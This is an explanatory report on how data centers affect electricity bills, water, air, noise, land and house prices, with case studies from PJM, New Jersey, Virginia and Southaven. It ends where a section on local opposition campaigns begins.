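Data centers have raised electricity costs in the mid-Atlantic states, largely because of forecast demand from projects that developers had not yet built. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed, and a few states have taken on large new users while their inflation-adjusted prices fell. A new data center raises other customers' bills if it adds more to the cost of the electricity system than it pays, and lowers them if it adds less.

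### How one customer changes another's bill

A large data center may need new substations and high-voltage lines. Developers often pay for the equipment that connects their own site, but they may not pay the full cost of work deeper in the grid. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research for Columbia University with funding from Google's charitable arm. It describes a report that found utilities frequently classify major lines and power plants as general reliability upgrades. All customers then share the cost, even if a data center created the need.

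A data center can also raise the market price of power where supply is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region needs 100,000 MW of power plants on call and pays every plant $100 per megawatt per day. New data centers add 5,000 MW of demand that only more expensive plants can meet, which raises the price paid to every plant to $150. Existing customers now pay $15 million a day instead of $10 million for the same capacity, even though the data centers pay the full price of everything they use, $750,000 a day.

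Bills fall when a data center uses a grid that already has room for it. A utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and 10 million megawatt-hours of sales has to charge $100 per megawatt-hour to cover them. If a data center raises sales to 12.5 million megawatt-hours and requires no new equipment, the utility can cover the same costs by charging $80.

Customers get that reduction only if regulators update the rates. In the opinion article *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, energy consultant Burgess (2026) writes that some utilities combine new cost estimates with older, lower sales figures. In the example, a rate based on last year's sales would stay at $100, and the utility would collect $1.25 billion to cover $1 billion of costs.

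### A $500 million example

The risk to households depends heavily on how long a data center stays. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for a 200 MW site and recovers the money evenly over 30 years, or about $16.7 million a year. The site pays $20 million a year toward the grid, on top of the cost of its power. The only other customers are 500,000 households, which cover any shortfall and share any surplus. The numbers are invented and leave out interest, upkeep and the utility's profit.

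| What happens | The site pays | Households, in total | Each household |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays 30 years | $600 million | Save $100 million | Saves $200 |
| It closes after five years | $100 million | Pay $400 million | Pays $800 |
| It closes after five years, but a contract requires at least $16.7 million a year for all 30 | $517 million | Save $17 million | Saves $33 |

Each household saves less than $7 a year if the site stays, but pays about $33 a year for the next 25 years if it closes early without a contract, for equipment that may sit unused. The possible annual loss is more than four times the possible gain, so a utility would have to be quite sure the customer will stay before taking this deal on households' behalf. The loss would be smaller if another large user took over the substation, which might happen.

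Utilities also earn a profit on what they build. A 7 percent return on the money not yet recovered would add about $540 million over the 30 years, more than doubling the cost. That profit gives utilities a reason to build for a data center even when its future is doubtful.

If the utility had attracted the site with a special contract at a discounted price of $10 million a year, households would lose about $13 a year each, even if the site never closed. Many data centers have confidential special contracts, according to the research that Rivera Rivota and colleagues reviewed, and consumer advocates often cannot check whether the price covers the cost.

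### The mid-Atlantic evidence

The best-documented increase is in the territory of PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey, Virginia and Ohio but not New York. PJM runs a capacity market, which uses an auction to set what it pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year. The price rises as forecast demand approaches the supply on offer. It rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024 to $329 for 2026 and $334 for 2027.

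PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much of this cost comes from data centers by comparing actual costs with what they would have been without data center demand. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38 percent) of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost, and $29.4 billion (46 percent) of the total cost of the last four auctions. Over those four auctions, the data center demand in PJM's forecasts grew from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW.

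In June 2025, customers began paying the capacity prices set in the earliest of these auctions. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity prices. For a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the difference of $11.11 per megawatt-hour adds about $117 a year, or just under $10 a month, if the utility passes it on evenly. The actual amount varies because utilities divide capacity costs among their customers in different ways.

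Most of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale costs came from the price of energy itself rather than capacity. Energy accounted for $23.47 of the $38.34 per megawatt-hour increase between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and January 2026 was especially expensive. Data centers may have pushed up energy prices too, since extra demand brings costlier plants into use. But the monitor's estimate covers only the capacity market and excludes any effect on energy or transmission costs, as Utility Dive (2026) pointed out in August.

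Much of the capacity cost is for data centers that do not exist yet. After the December 2025 auction, Utility Dive reported that sites still to be built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion the monitor then attributed to data centers. If some of them are never built, customers will have paid to reserve power that those sites never use. In March, when auctions had already fixed prices through May 2028, the monitor called the effect of these additions "significant and irreversible" (Utility Dive, 2026). The next auction fixed prices for another year.

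These totals overstate what customers will pay, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that cover part of their needs. PJM gave this warning about the $16.4 billion total, according to BTW Media.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, blame PJM more than the data centers. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, and spent six months rebuilding the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in the model cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Only subscribers can see their method, so the figure is hard to check. Even if it is right, data centers may also have raised prices, because a badly designed auction can turn a moderate rise in demand into a very large rise in price. Without the rise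 in demand, the errors would have cost much less.

A study funded by Rutgers University's New Jersey State Policy Lab found that data centers were "mostly not yet" raising household bills in the state (Tuvel, 2026, *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?*). This finding is hard to reconcile with the monitor's estimate, since New Jersey buys capacity at PJM's prices. Geography may explain part of the difference, because New Jersey's own data centers could have little effect on local bills while those in Virginia and Ohio raise the capacity price for the whole region.

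In 2024, customers in seven PJM states also took on $4.3 billion in charges for transmission projects needed to connect data centers, according to an analysis cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues. Another $2.5 billion in similar projects was pending for 2025. These charges are separate from the capacity costs, so a household in Virginia or Ohio may be paying both.

### Where growth has kept prices down

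Nationally, states where electricity demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases, and in some, prices fell in real terms. Rivera Rivota and colleagues explain that most grid spending in those years went to replacing old equipment, which utilities would have done anyway, so new customers helped pay for it. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, likewise points to places where rates rose the most while demand fell. It adds that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research lab, found similar results everywhere except in the PJM region.

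Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota all took on large industrial users and data centers while inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell. According to Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, prices fell because wind and solar power served the new demand for less than the system's average cost, and because the new users shared the cost of the existing grid.

These comparisons between states do not prove that growth lowered prices. Prices also affect growth, since developers look for cheap power and high prices lead existing customers to use less. Local evidence is less favorable to the industry. A Georgia Tech working paper cited by E3 found a small average increase in retail rates after the first data center arrived in a county, though it covered only some counties. Another study in the Columbia review found wholesale prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than in places more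 than 150 miles away, probably because crowded lines make power more expensive to deliver there.

One study found that, under current rates, very large data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi either had no effect on other customers' rates or paid more than the added cost of serving them. For a typical 100 MW site, the surplus was about $3.4 million in 2025 and is projected to reach $6.1 million by 2030. Spread across a million households, $3.4 million is $3.40 each per year.

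The same research includes a much bolder estimate for PG&E, the main utility in northern California. Every gigawatt of new data centers could cut household bills by 1 to 2 percent, so the 10 GW in the company's pipeline could cut them by more than 10 percent. The estimate is based on PG&E's grid running at only 45 percent of capacity on average. But utilities build for the busiest hours of the year, and data centers run then too. The existing grid may have room for the first gigawatt, but the tenth could need new lines and power plants whose cost uses up the savings. The full cut also depends on developers building all 10 GW, which is unlikely.

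### Why the findings differ

Timing explains a good deal, because the favorable evidence mostly covers years when the country had spare power plants and demand was barely growing. In 2025, average household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation. Senator Borrello cited Virginia in the New York debate as proof that data centers and cheap power go together. Prices there had fallen in real terms, but they rose in 2025. The increases may continue, because private utilities asked regulators for $18 billion in rate increases that year, the most since the mid-1980s, according to the Berkeley lab.

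The effect on bills also depends on market rules. In PJM, a forecast of future demand can raise the capacity price for everyone years before a data center opens. In states without a capacity market, customers pay mainly for what the utility builds, and they usually start paying later. Rhodium Group, an energy research firm, found that growth in demand was associated with lower prices nationally, but that proposed data centers were already raising prices in PJM.

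Average prices also don't show how costs are divided among customers. From 2019 to 2024, household rates rose 27 percent, while commercial and industrial rates rose 19 percent. A state's average price can therefore look moderate while household bills climb, though data centers did not cause the whole gap. A November 2026 study found that the costs of powering AI data centers fell disproportionately on lower-income rural households (CBS News, *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*, 2026). NPR's *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) concluded that it is difficult to determine how much households gain or how much they pay for it.

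Data centers are therefore one of several causes of rising bills, and outside PJM they have probably not been the main one so far. Old equipment, storms, wildfires and natural gas prices have also added costs. Bills also depend on which kinds of power plants are built. In a July statement, Earthjustice cited modeling by Energy Innovation, a think tank, in which meeting new demand with fossil fuels would add $29.7 billion a year to bills by 2030, while clean energy would save $5 billion. Those figures cover all growth in demand, not only data centers.

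### Is there enough power?

High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but in PJM they have not attracted enough. After the latest auction, the region was 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, even counting capacity secured elsewhere. The shortfall means PJM would have less in reserve if several plants failed on a very hot or very cold day, but it does not make blackouts certain.

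PJM's board responded in July with plans for a special "backstop" purchase of capacity and for cutting power to data centers when supply is tight (Howland, 2026, in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). The plans go to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale power markets. Cutting off even a few large users during the few hours when reserves matter most could protect everyone else.

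By early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users, which eliminated much of the projected shortage. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the backstop purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The size of the revision helps explain why state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead threatened reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

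Data centers can also strain the grid by disconnecting suddenly. If a power line fault causes many of them to switch to backup generators at once, the grid has far more power than it needs, and operators have seconds to restore the balance. The Columbia review notes that such losses of demand have sometimes led to instability.

### How to protect other customers

A separate rate class, like the one in New York's bill, works best for equipment that clearly serves data centers. If a transmission line also serves two towns and a factory, regulators still have to argue over how to split its cost.

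Minimum payments address the risk that a site will use less power than its owner promised. For example, a developer who reserves 200 MW might have to pay for at least 160 MW every month, even if the site draws only 50. An exit fee addresses the risk that the site will close. In the $500 million example, a fee of about $417 million after five years would cover all the costs the utility had not yet recovered.

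Neither protects anyone if the customer cannot pay. A developer may set up a subsidiary that owns one building and little else, and if the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the utility may recover little of what it is owed. To reduce this risk, regulators can require a deposit, a bank guarantee or a commitment from the parent company. These requirements also discourage speculative projects, because a developer who has to put up $50 million is less likely to request the same 300 MW from three utilities.

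Contracts and rate classes do little about market prices, which rise for everyone when supply is short. To limit those increases, a data center has to bring new supply or use less power at critical times. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the main capacity auction and buy capacity for them in a separate one, so that only they would pay the higher price. BTW Media reports a related proposal under which new data centers would sign 15-year contracts for new power plants.

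When a data center brings its own power, other customers benefit only if that power is new. A company that builds a gas plant on its own land adds supply, but the plant may pollute the area, and the company may still want the grid as a backup. The utility would then have to keep lines and reserves ready for a customer that rarely uses them, and someone would have to pay for them.

Studies cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues estimate that the country could also meet about 260 GW of demand growth without new plants, through measures such as more efficient buildings, better use of existing lines, and networks of home batteries and appliances that respond when power is short.

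### New Jersey's laws

New Jersey has gone further than New York in writing such protections into law. On July 7, 2026, Governor Mikie Sherrill signed three bills on electricity costs. One requires the state's Board of Public Utilities to create a separate rate class for large data centers, which must pay for the infrastructure that serves them. Another gives the state more control over transmission projects. The third ends an extra profit that utilities earned for belonging to the regional grid.

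Sources disagree on how large a data center must be to fall under the rate class. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) gives a threshold of 50 MW, but the definition in the fourth reprint of the New Jersey Legislature's *A796* refers to 100 MW of peak load.

The transmission law may matter more to households than it first appears because it covers "supplemental" projects, which utilities plan for their own systems. These projects made up about 79 percent of what New Jersey customers paid for transmission between 2008 and 2025, or $14.7 billion, according to state figures in The Jersey Vindicator. The state accounts for about 12 percent of PJM's demand but almost 22 percent of its spending on such projects. Much of this spending predates the AI boom, which supports the view that data centers are only part of the problem.

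It is too early to say whether the laws work. Utilities have 180 days to propose the new rates, so the deadline would be early January 2027 if that section took effect on signing. Knapp (2026) reports in *Who will pay for data centers' growing electricity demands in NJ?* that in late October the board was still working out who should pay for grid upgrades, how developers should guarantee their payments and what happens when projects fail.

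New Jersey announced that ratepayers would save more than $1 billion a year, citing the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics. That estimate combines the three laws with everything else the administration had done in six months, so it does not show how much the data center law alone will save. The head of NJBIA, a state business group, opposed special rates for "an emerging industry" and disputed that data centers are the main cause of rising bills. Even if that is correct, it is a weak argument against the rate class, because the law is meant for data centers that do not pay their full cost, and those that already do would lose little under it.

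New Jersey cannot solve the problem of regional prices alone, because it can set terms for a data center in Newark but not for one in Virginia whose demand raises the price of the same capacity.

### New York and the companies' promises

PJM's figures do not apply to New York, which has its own grid operator and capacity market. New York's operator buys capacity for six months or less at a time, so a data center that is planned but not built is less likely to raise prices there. Data centers could still raise prices if they opened faster than new power plants, and customers in the state's industrial regions could still have to pay for new power lines.

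The Public Service Commission had not adopted final rules in the Energize NY Development case by early December, and the cost protections in the governor's order are still proposals. Having data centers pay for grid equipment in advance would remove most of the risk in the $500 million example, and an insurance pool would spread that risk among data centers instead of households. The order's suggestions on clean energy and cutting electricity use at critical times are better suited to keeping market prices down.

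Some companies have promised to pay their own way without waiting for regulators, including Microsoft, which made commitments on electricity costs in 2026. A company can fairly easily pay the utility for its own substation, but offsetting its effect on market prices is harder. A company that pays the going rate for every megawatt it uses may believe it has covered its costs, even though its demand raised that rate for everyone else. To make up for this, it would have to add as much supply as it uses, in the same region and by the time the data center opens, or compensate other customers directly.

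A company can also revise its promise if its finances change, unless the promise is written into a contract that a regulator can enforce.

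## What do data centers do to water, air, noise and land nearby?

A data center's effect on its neighbors depends mostly on how it cools its equipment and where its power comes from. A site with dry cooling and a grid connection may use little water and pollute the air mainly when it tests its backup generators, but a site that burns gas in its own turbines can raise pollution for miles around.

### Water

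In an evaporative cooling system, warm water from the building falls through moving air in an outdoor tower. Part of the water evaporates and carries the heat away, and the rest goes back inside. Minerals build up in the water that remains, so operators regularly drain some of it and add fresh water.

Companies often promote "closed-loop" cooling, in which the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, warns that these systems can still consume water, because the heat has to leave the building. A sealed loop around the chips may pass its heat to an outdoor tower that evaporates water. If it passes the heat to a dry cooler instead, which works like a car radiator, the site needs very little water after the first fill. Filling the chilled-water loop at a 100 MW center takes as much water as three to eight homes use indoors in a year.

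Meta's campus in Indiana has closed-loop liquid cooling but will require 8 million gallons of water a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). That figure is probably a peak, not a daily average. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an unnamed campus that appears to be the same one and say it will evaporate water only on the hottest days.

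A data center's water use is often measured in litres evaporated per kilowatt-hour of electricity its computers use. Computers that draw 100 MW, or 100,000 kilowatts, all day use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours. At one litre per kilowatt-hour, the site would evaporate 2.4 million litres a day, or about 630,000 gallons.

About 4,600 average homes together use 630,000 gallons of water a day indoors, at Masanet's figure of 138 gallons each. Over a year, a farmer applying two feet of irrigation water would use the same amount on about 355 acres. The comparison with homes understates the data center's effect, because homes return most of their water through the sewers. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take in, compared with 12 percent for other customers of public water systems. At that rate, the site would need to take in about 840,000 gallons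 a day to evaporate 630,000.

In 2024, average water use among 12 large data center operators ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site might evaporate from 38,000 to 860,000 gallons a day.

Averages also understate water use on the hottest days, when evaporative systems need the most water. A center's highest daily use is often six times its average, and a utility has to build enough pipes, pumps and treatment plants to meet that peak. Han and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW center with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of daily capacity, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. A representative of the water authority in Newton County, Georgia, said "we just don't have the water" when a data center requested 6 million gallons a day.

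Nationally, data centers use a modest amount of water. If they become no more efficient, they will account for about 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the water that public systems withdraw in 2030, but 4 to 7 percent of the water those systems' customers consume. Crop irrigation accounts for 43 percent of all water withdrawals in the lower 48 states.

But water is hard to move over long distances, so data centers can use a small share of the nation's water and still take too much from one place. Suppose rain refills an aquifer at 5 million gallons a day and existing wells pump 4.5 million. If a data center pumps another 840,000 gallons a day, the water level falls year after year, and shallow household wells may run dry first. The same center on the shore of a Great Lake would barely affect the supply.

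Northern Virginia has 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a university policy brief, explains that the evidence there does not support the claim that data centers are "drying up our water." The industry accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the state's water withdrawals, and about 83 percent of its data centers use no more water than an average large office building. Such a building uses about 6.7 million gallons a year, according to Henrico Citizen's *Development of data centers could triple energy demands if unconstrained*. The data center in the 100 MW example would evaporate 34 times as much, so the statewide figures are a poor guide to water use at a very large site with evaporative cooling.

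A later state study found Virginia's groundwater law too weak. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Study on Data Centers Calls for Tighter Water Regulations* (2026) reported that regulators were increasingly telling local governments in one coastal district to switch to rivers and other surface water because groundwater was under strain. A state senator there had been raising the problem for at least 15 years, so data centers did not start it, but new ones could make it worse.

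Some very large estimates of data centers' water use also include the water that power plants use. Hydropower causes the most confusion because researchers disagree about how much of a reservoir's evaporation to attribute to electricity generation. Masanet shows that one US dataset can yield either 84 or 4.32 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the accounting. Choices about what to count and how to count it could change an estimate of the industry's total water use about 24-fold.

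### The trade between water and power

Evaporative cooling saves electricity. A dry cooler cannot cool liquid below the outside air temperature, so on a hot day the site may need to run chillers, which use a lot of power. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that say evaporative cooling cuts a site's electricity use by 25 to 35 percent. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives the same range only for peak cooling power, which would be a much smaller saving. The gap also narrows over a whole year. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry data center used 6.4 to 10.2 percent more total electricity per unit of computing than its evaporative one.

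Saving water on site can increase water use elsewhere, because cooling with less water usually takes more electricity, and many power plants evaporate water. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) notes that the extra use may occur in a different river basin. A town with a failing aquifer may still be right to insist on dry cooling if the power plants draw on a river with water to spare.

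New AI equipment may make this choice easier. Masanet says some chips could be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C (113°F), which would let a dry cooler work without chillers until the outside air reached about 40°C (104°F). Operators can also combine the two methods. In a two-year trial at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a hybrid system cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour without reducing energy efficiency.

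### Air: diesel generators

Most large data centers keep diesel generators for power failures. The engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. Emission factors compiled in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) imply that a diesel generator without pollution controls emits about 45 times as much NOx per unit of electricity as a gas plant.

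But data centers' generators seldom run. Virginia's data centers hold permits for nearly 9,000 of them, according to Virginia Conservation Network's *Addressing Data Center Impacts* (2025), a campaign document that cites state records. In 2023 the generators emitted only 7 percent of what their permits allowed, mostly during maintenance tests, Virginia Mercury (2024) reported from an audit by the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission. They produced less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions. The commission concluded that existing rules largely prevented harm.

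Axios' *New reports raise pollution questions about Virginia data centers* (2026) describes a more worrying Washington Post analysis of the generators' permits, which found that pollution from the generators could worsen respiratory problems. The permits allow about 14 times what the engines emitted in 2023, so an estimate based on them is a better guide to a long regional blackout than to an ordinary year. Cleaner engines, batteries and limits on testing during smoggy weather would reduce the risk.

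### Air: the turbines in Southaven

On-site gas turbines can do more damage than backup generators because they may run all day. The best-measured case is in Southaven, Mississippi, where SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) uses mobile turbines to power its Colossus 2 data center, just across the state line in Memphis. By August 2026 there were 69 turbines, and only 14 had selective catalytic reduction, which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the NOx into nitrogen and water.

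Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases. They compared air within 5 km of the turbines with air in similar areas 10 to 20 km away, at the same hours and dates in 2026 and the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose about 49 percent relative to the earlier average. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in any year since 2020.

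The turbines are very likely the cause. The increase grew as the fleet expanded, and it extended downwind and faded with distance. To produce the increase, two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did. But the satellites measured all the nitrogen dioxide in the lower atmosphere above each place, so people at ground level did not necessarily breathe 49 percent more.

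About 116,000 people live in the area with the clearest increase, two-thirds of them in Tennessee. Most are Black. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor, and the nearest recently active one is 25 km away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles formed from the turbine fleet's NOx cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80 percent of them outside Mississippi. A different estimate of the health risk from particles raises the total to about 8.5. Neither figure includes the effects of ozone or of particles the turbines emit directly, or asthma caused by nitrogen dioxide itself.

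The amount of NOx is also in dispute. Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 kg an hour from the turbine models and how much each one ran. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, estimated 870 kg an hour from satellite data, about four times as much. They multiplied their satellite result by 1.78 because the same method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with stack monitors. Without that correction, their estimate would still be more than twice the lower one. Records of gas deliveries to the site fit the lower estimate better. If the higher one is right and deaths rise in proportion, the fleet would cause about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4.

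Both estimates far exceed the 47 kg an hour that the state's permit allows for 41 permanent turbines at the same site, all of which must have catalytic controls. Mississippi did not require these controls on the mobile turbines because it classed them as temporary.

Adding pollution controls to every mobile turbine that lacks them would prevent about 88 percent of the estimated deaths. The health benefits of controls on a new turbine take nine or ten years to exceed the cost, but a temporary turbine may stay at one site for only a year or two before moving to another. A regulator who counts only the benefits during that stay, or only the benefits to one state's residents, will conclude that the controls are not worth buying.

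With pollution controls, the turbines can emit less NOx per megawatt-hour than the plants that would otherwise meet the demand. Even without controls, the fleet's total health damage per megawatt-hour is about equal to the grid's when sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because some grid power comes from coal. But much of the turbines' nitrogen dioxide settles over one group of neighborhoods.

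### Noise

Cooling fans and chillers run day and night, and transformers hum. Generators add louder noise during tests. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud.

In *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, Bray and Dominici (2026) collected noise levels reported at named sites, ranging from 39 to above 70 decibels. They found no peer-reviewed study that had measured noise at a named large US data center with properly calibrated equipment. Many of the US readings came from residents' own meters, so the figures below are rough and not directly comparable.

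| Site | What someone measured | Reported decibels, dB(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, New South Wales, Australia | Enclosed generator, from 1 m away | 75–77 |
| Same generator | From 20–60 m away | 52–58 |
| Amazon, Prince William County, Virginia | Before fan replacement | About 58–65 |
| Same Amazon site | After fan replacement | About 48–55 |
| Vantage, Loudoun County, Virginia | At a residential property line | 51–53 |

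In open air, sound from a single small source drops about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A fan that measures 60 decibels at 100 m would measure about 54 at 200 m and 48 at 400 m. Wind, temperature and the number of fans can change these figures considerably.

Residents often complain less about loudness than about a constant hum, usually between about 70 and 140 hertz, near the bottom of a man's speaking range. Its pitch depends on the machinery. At a site in North Dakota, consultants identified a tone of 118 hertz, which fits a six-bladed fan turning 1,180 times a minute (6 × 1,180 ÷ 60 = 118).

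Most noise ordinances use dB(A), a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sounds because people hear them less well. A pure 100-hertz hum at 60 decibels measures about 41 dB(A). Low-pitched sounds also pass through walls and around barriers more easily than high-pitched ones, so a site can meet its legal limit even if its hum reaches bedrooms. The Vantage readings were below the local limit of 55, yet residents reported a hum and vibration. Virginia's auditors similarly said that local ordinances were not designed for this kind of noise (WHRO, 2024).

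Food & Water Watch went beyond the evidence when it warned Governor Hochul of "dangerous noise levels" in a July letter. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list a federal guideline of 70 decibels, averaged over 24 hours, to protect hearing, and most readings near homes are lower. Annoyance is a much better-supported concern. Studies of other low-frequency noise consistently link it to annoyance and less certainly to poor sleep, but Bray and Dominici found no study of data center noise and residents' health. The sites in their review may also be louder than average, because people rarely measure noise at quiet data centers.

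Amazon replaced fans in Prince William County, which reduced the noise by about 10 decibels and cost $30 million by residents' estimate. Choosing quieter fans and a site farther from homes before construction is cheaper. Liquid cooling removes many of the fans inside the building, but most sites still need some outdoors, so a cooling system that saves water is not necessarily quiet. Separate local limits on low-frequency noise would also give developers a reason to reduce the hum.

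### Land and habitat

Large campuses take up hundreds of acres. CyrusOne's planned 600 MW center in Sangamon County, Illinois, would cover 280 acres, and Project Cardinal in Yorkville, near Chicago, would put 14 buildings on 1,000 acres. Power lines, substations and roads need more land. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* notes that this construction paves over soil and breaks up habitat. One inch of rain on 100 acres of roof and pavement produces about 2.7 million gallons of runoff, which can flood or erode a stream unless the developer builds ponds to hold it.

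The letter to Hochul also accused data centers of "devouring land". If each of the 28 large centers in Senator Gonzalez's count took 280 acres, together they would use about 7,800 acres, or roughly 0.1 percent of the state's 6.5 million acres of farmland. That phrase exaggerates the statewide effect, but a single project can still take a town's best soil or divide a wetland. Building on old industrial land avoids much of that damage, though noise and water use may remain problems.

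Data center companies can also outbid other buyers for land. In Loudoun County, a housing developer received more than $2 million an acre for a site once planned for 800 homes, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land*.

### House prices

A data center's effect on house prices depends on how close the house is. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), a Princeton University thesis, compared homes within 1.5 miles of a completed data center in Virginia or Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away. On average, prices did not clearly change, but near mid-size and large data centers they fell by 1.3 to 1.8 percent, or about $5,200 to $7,200 on a $400,000 house. The true loss could be larger if buyers had already offered less when the project was announced.

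A separate nationwide study of the largest technology companies' sites found a 6.8 percent loss in home values that faded beyond about 14 km, according to *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) in The Close, a real estate publication.

Studies of whole counties or labor markets tend to find increases in home prices. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a data center with places where a developer canceled one, and finds home prices 2 to 5 percent higher where the center was built. Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are donors. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also finds lasting increases in house prices, along with more water use. These results can fit with Liu's, because a data center might raise prices across a county by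 bringing in business while making the closest homes less attractive than those a few miles away.

Other claims, about home prices, are more confident but rest on weaker evidence. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports higher prices near data centers in Northern Virginia, but its researcher attributes this at least partly to nearby amenities. An appraisal related to a proposed data center in Indiana found that homes close to existing centers had gained 42 percent in value, compared with 41 percent in the surrounding areas. Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern* notes that the nearby homes had gained more in only one of the four counties studied.

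### Why efficiency scores miss local harm

The industry usually measures a data center's resource use with ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use, so a PUE of 1.1 means cooling and other equipment use 10 percent as much electricity as the computers. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is litres of water per kilowatt-hour used by the computers, and carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) is carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour used by the computers.

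A data center with a good ratio can still have a large local effect. A 1,000 MW campus with a WUE of 0.2 uses 4.8 million litres of water a day, twice as much as a 100 MW site with a WUE of 1. The ratio also doesn't account for whether the water comes from a large lake or a shrinking aquifer, and a yearly average doesn't show demand on the hottest day. None of the three scores covers noise, NOx or land.

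In September 2026, Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond PUE*, proposed a quarterly audit to fill some of these gaps. Each site would get a score out of 100, with the following weights:

- water: 25 percent
- energy efficiency: 20 percent
- carbon and renewable power: 20 percent
- local disclosure and impact, including groundwater levels and complaints: 20 percent
- compliance with regulations: 15 percent

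Water would count for more in dry regions, and a serious unresolved violation would cap the total score at about 40. Auditors would also rate how well verified each figure was, on a scale from no public data to direct access to the site's meters.

Three Illinois projects show why verification matters. In Yorkville, developers first projected that Project Cardinal would use 500,000 gallons of water a day. By July 2026, with a switch to air cooling, the projection had fallen to 42,500. The city can penalize use above 71,400 gallons in a day, which makes the lower figure more credible than a promise alone. DeKalb limits a Meta data center to 200,000 gallons a day and reads the meter itself, but does not publish the readings. CyrusOne had announced closed-loop cooling in Sangamon County but had no public water limit. Sultana and Ahmed could not calculate a full verified score for any of the three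 from public records.

The proposal still has gaps. Its weights are a matter of judgment, and it has no separate category for noise or air pollution. Noise would count mainly through residents' complaints, and local air pollution mainly through violations. Because Mississippi allowed the Southaven turbines to run without ordinary air permits, a similar site might score well on compliance despite causing the kind of pollution that satellites measured in Southaven.

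## How does a local campaign stop or delay a project?

A local campaign has its best chance of stopping a data center while the developer still needs a rezoning, because elected officials are free to refuse one. Once a project has its approvals, opponents can usually win only a delay, a smaller plan or stricter rules for the next developer.

### Finding out early

Residents who hear of a project before the developer applies have time to find allies, study the zoning code and reach officials before a deal takes shape. Because early talks are often secret, campaigners watch for indirect signs such as land sales, permit filings and requests for power. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition and belongs to the AI security firm 10a Labs, found that a rumor was enough to set off organized resistance in some places, Rogelberg reported in *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026).

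Early publicity also warns the developer, who may hurry to file an application before a moratorium takes effect, as happened in Seattle. In Utah, the news came late, and opponents of the Stratos project had only two days before the scheduled vote.

### Filling the hearing

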